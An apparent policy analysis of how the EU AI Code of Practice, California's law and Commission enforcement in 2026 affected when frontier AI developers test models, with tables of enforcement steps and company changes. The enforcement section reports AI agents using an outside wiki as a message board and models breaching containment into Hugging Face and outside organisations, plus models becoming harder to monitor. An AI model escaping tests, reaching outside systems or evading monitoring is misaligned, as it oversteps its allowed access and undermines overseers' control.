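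Separate documents are also easier to revise. Anthropic would have had to check each of its frequent policy revisions against the law if one text had served both purposes. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having two documents, saying it wants the Preparedness Framework to evolve with the science.

Outsiders can no longer learn everything a company has to do from its best-known policy. Anthropic can remove a testing interval from the policy and still have a legal duty to test. A reader who compares only the old and new versions would see a looser timetable and might miss the obligations that remain.

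The new laws may have influenced Anthropic's Risk Reports. The reports are due every three to six months, which matches the three months California normally sets for summaries of internal risk assessments and the six months the Code sets for updated Model Reports. GovAI finds the information in the reports broadly consistent with what both sets of rules require. However, Anthropic's old testing intervals were also three and then six months, so the match could be a coincidence. GovAI presents the reports mainly as making up for other changes, including the loss of the commitment to pause.

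Google DeepMind made its changes in version 3.0 of its main framework, announced in September 2025, two months after the final Code. This version has a decision process that closely resembles the Code's and a new critical level for harmful manipulation. The Code may well have influenced both. It is less likely to have prompted the company's review before some large-scale internal deployments, because it sets no deadline for a review at that point.

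xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, yet METR found no evaluation schedule in its framework that December. xAI may have put a schedule in the document it gives the AI Office. It may also have changed very little.

The public often cannot tell whether a company changed its timing because of the Code. CSET warned that the Code's narrow publication rules would limit public scrutiny, which proved more accurate than the prediction in the AI Frontiers article that companies would publish summaries allowing outside scrutiny.

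### What outside comparisons can show

METR's December 2025 survey found that nine of the twelve company frameworks specified when or how often to test. It counted written promises at a single point in time, so it does not show how many of the nine had a schedule before the Code, or whether any of those companies tested on time.

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 figures on outside testers' access come closer to measuring timing, because they cover what companies did as well as what they promised. But the models all came out in 2025, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties, and some came out before those duties began. The figures are therefore best used as a baseline. If the institute collected the same data for models released in 2027, comparing the two sets could show whether outside testers were getting more time.

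METR's example Safety and Security Framework provides some indirect evidence. Although METR originated the idea of company frameworks, it based the example primarily on the Code, and only secondarily on the common elements of company policies and on California's law. This suggests that the existing policies did not contain enough to satisfy the Code. It supports CSET's view of what the Code requires on paper, but is little evidence of whether developers have changed their behaviour.

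### Enforcement since August 2026

A legal deadline is more likely to change a company's behaviour if someone checks it. The Commission has used its new powers quickly, though it has mostly asked questions so far:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 10 August | Detailed rules on model evaluations and fines enter into force |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
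| 11 September | The Commission publicly raises the possibility of a recall |
| 14 October | Euronews reports an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 23 November | The AI Office briefs its scientific advisers on its first enforcement actions |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules of 10 August cover practical matters such as how a developer must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. The Commission can therefore run its own tests instead of relying on a Model Report. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says these powers extend to evaluations before release. If the Commission used them that way, it could examine a model before the Code requires a signatory to report on it.

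In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the August requests went to more than 30 providers. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative before August, but the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

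The Commission can fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to its requests. A company without trigger points therefore risks a fine if it claims to have them, even if the Commission never tests a model. Before ordering a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue with it. During the dialogue, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This could turn a vague promise to test at "appropriate" points into a fixed schedule.

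In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. Incident reports have the most precise deadlines in the Code, but without the filing date, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met them.

Regnier also reminded developers that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra. The developers had already assessed both models themselves, so ENISA's tests were a later check on their results.

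The most important case so far concerns models that escaped from tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic over a model that got into three outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

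The answer will affect how early the Commission can act. If the lawyers are right, a developer could have a serious failure during testing and no EU duty concerning it until release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that OpenAI was required to report the Hugging Face incident, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

The Commission kept questioning both companies while this dispute went on. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked them about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. The panel, a group of independent experts, contributed some of the questions. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are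 becoming harder to monitor.

None of the steps made public by late November was a fine or an order to withdraw a model. That month, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders in an open letter to ensure that the Commission would go further if necessary. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims about compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Both kinds of claim matter for timing. For example, a developer that understated its compute could miss the notification deadline without anyone noticing.

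Checking such claims requires staff, and before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of codes of practice, particularly as technical standards emerge. The Commission's account of the scientific panel's November meeting does not mention a review of the Code, and neither do Uuk's summaries of that month's AI Board and Advisory Forum meetings. Preparations could be under way without an announcement, but developers currently have no public date for new wording.

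The Code's practical meaning can change without a review. In October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the Code's rules on responsibility for risk inside a company. It includes a checklist for dividing up four roles: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report concerns who manages risk rather than when, but a similar report on trigger points could give signatories a clearer idea of how often to test during training.

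### Separating the Code from other causes

Several other things changed in the same period. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York adopted its own, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Models improved quickly, some of them broke out of tests, and competition made companies less willing to slow down alone. Most changes in timing have at least one plausible cause besides the Code:

| Change | Date | Effect on timing | Other likely causes |
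|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind reviews some large-scale internal deployments in advance | September 2025 | Earlier review | Concern about automated AI research |
| Anthropic drops its testing intervals and introduces Risk Reports | February 2026 | Looser testing, regular reporting | Competition; Californian law |
| OpenAI adopts a six-month decision on Model Reports | May 2026 | New regular date | None obvious |
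| OpenAI pauses training and extends monitoring | August 2026 | More checks and stops during development | The Hugging Face breach; Astra's test results |
| Anthropic delays training and release | November 2026 | Later training and release | Weak misuse filters; security and alignment concerns |

The effect of California's law is the hardest to separate from the Code's because their requirements overlap. California requires large developers to publish a framework, review it every year and explain material changes within 30 days. It also requires a transparency report by the time a new model is deployed. OpenAI treats the Code's Model Report as the equivalent of that transparency report. If the EU had never adopted the Code, OpenAI would probably still have a yearly review and a report at release.

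Google DeepMind and OpenAI dropped their compute-based testing steps before the drafters removed such steps from the Code. The companies were therefore not following the Code when they made this change, and their decision may have influenced the drafters. That influence would fit GovAI's account of the frameworks as a foundation for the Code, although the drafters would also have adopted a loosening of those frameworks.

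Anthropic's changes in February 2026 are also hard to attribute to the Code, which had not changed since July 2025 and contains nothing that would encourage a company to drop its own testing intervals. Anthropic said it weakened its commitments because of competition. The Code could have made that decision easier, since the company knew some legal duties would remain if it loosened its own policy, but this is speculative, and Anthropic has not given it as a reason.

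Companies may also have changed their timing before the final Code appeared in July 2025, since the first draft had been public since November 2024. A comparison that began in July 2025 would miss those changes, but one that began earlier would include changes that companies made for other reasons.

A better test would compare signatories with non-signatories over time. Suppose signatories gave outside testers an average of three weeks before the Code and five weeks afterwards, while non-signatories went from two weeks to three. The estimated effect of signing would be

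(5 − 3) − (3 − 2) = 1 week.

The subtraction removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as better testing methods. But there are so few large non-signatories that one unusual release could reverse the result. Non-signatories also have to obey the AI Act, and the Commission uses the Code to help judge their alternative ways of complying. If Meta gave testers more time for that reason, the calculation would understate the Code's effect.

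Duties that appear only in the Code offer the best chance of isolating its influence. California does not require six-month Model Report updates, outside evaluators for each systemic risk, or a forecast of when a company's models will reach the next tier. On the public evidence, OpenAI has adopted a weaker version of the six-month rule and still treats outside evaluators as optional.

The AI Office has more information than outsiders because it receives notifications, frameworks and Model Reports, and can ask companies when they started each round of tests. If it published the average number of days between the first full evaluation and release, without naming companies, outsiders could see whether that period had grown since enforcement began. It is currently asking OpenAI and Anthropic what they changed after the incidents, so their answers will reveal more about the effect of the incidents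 than of the Code.
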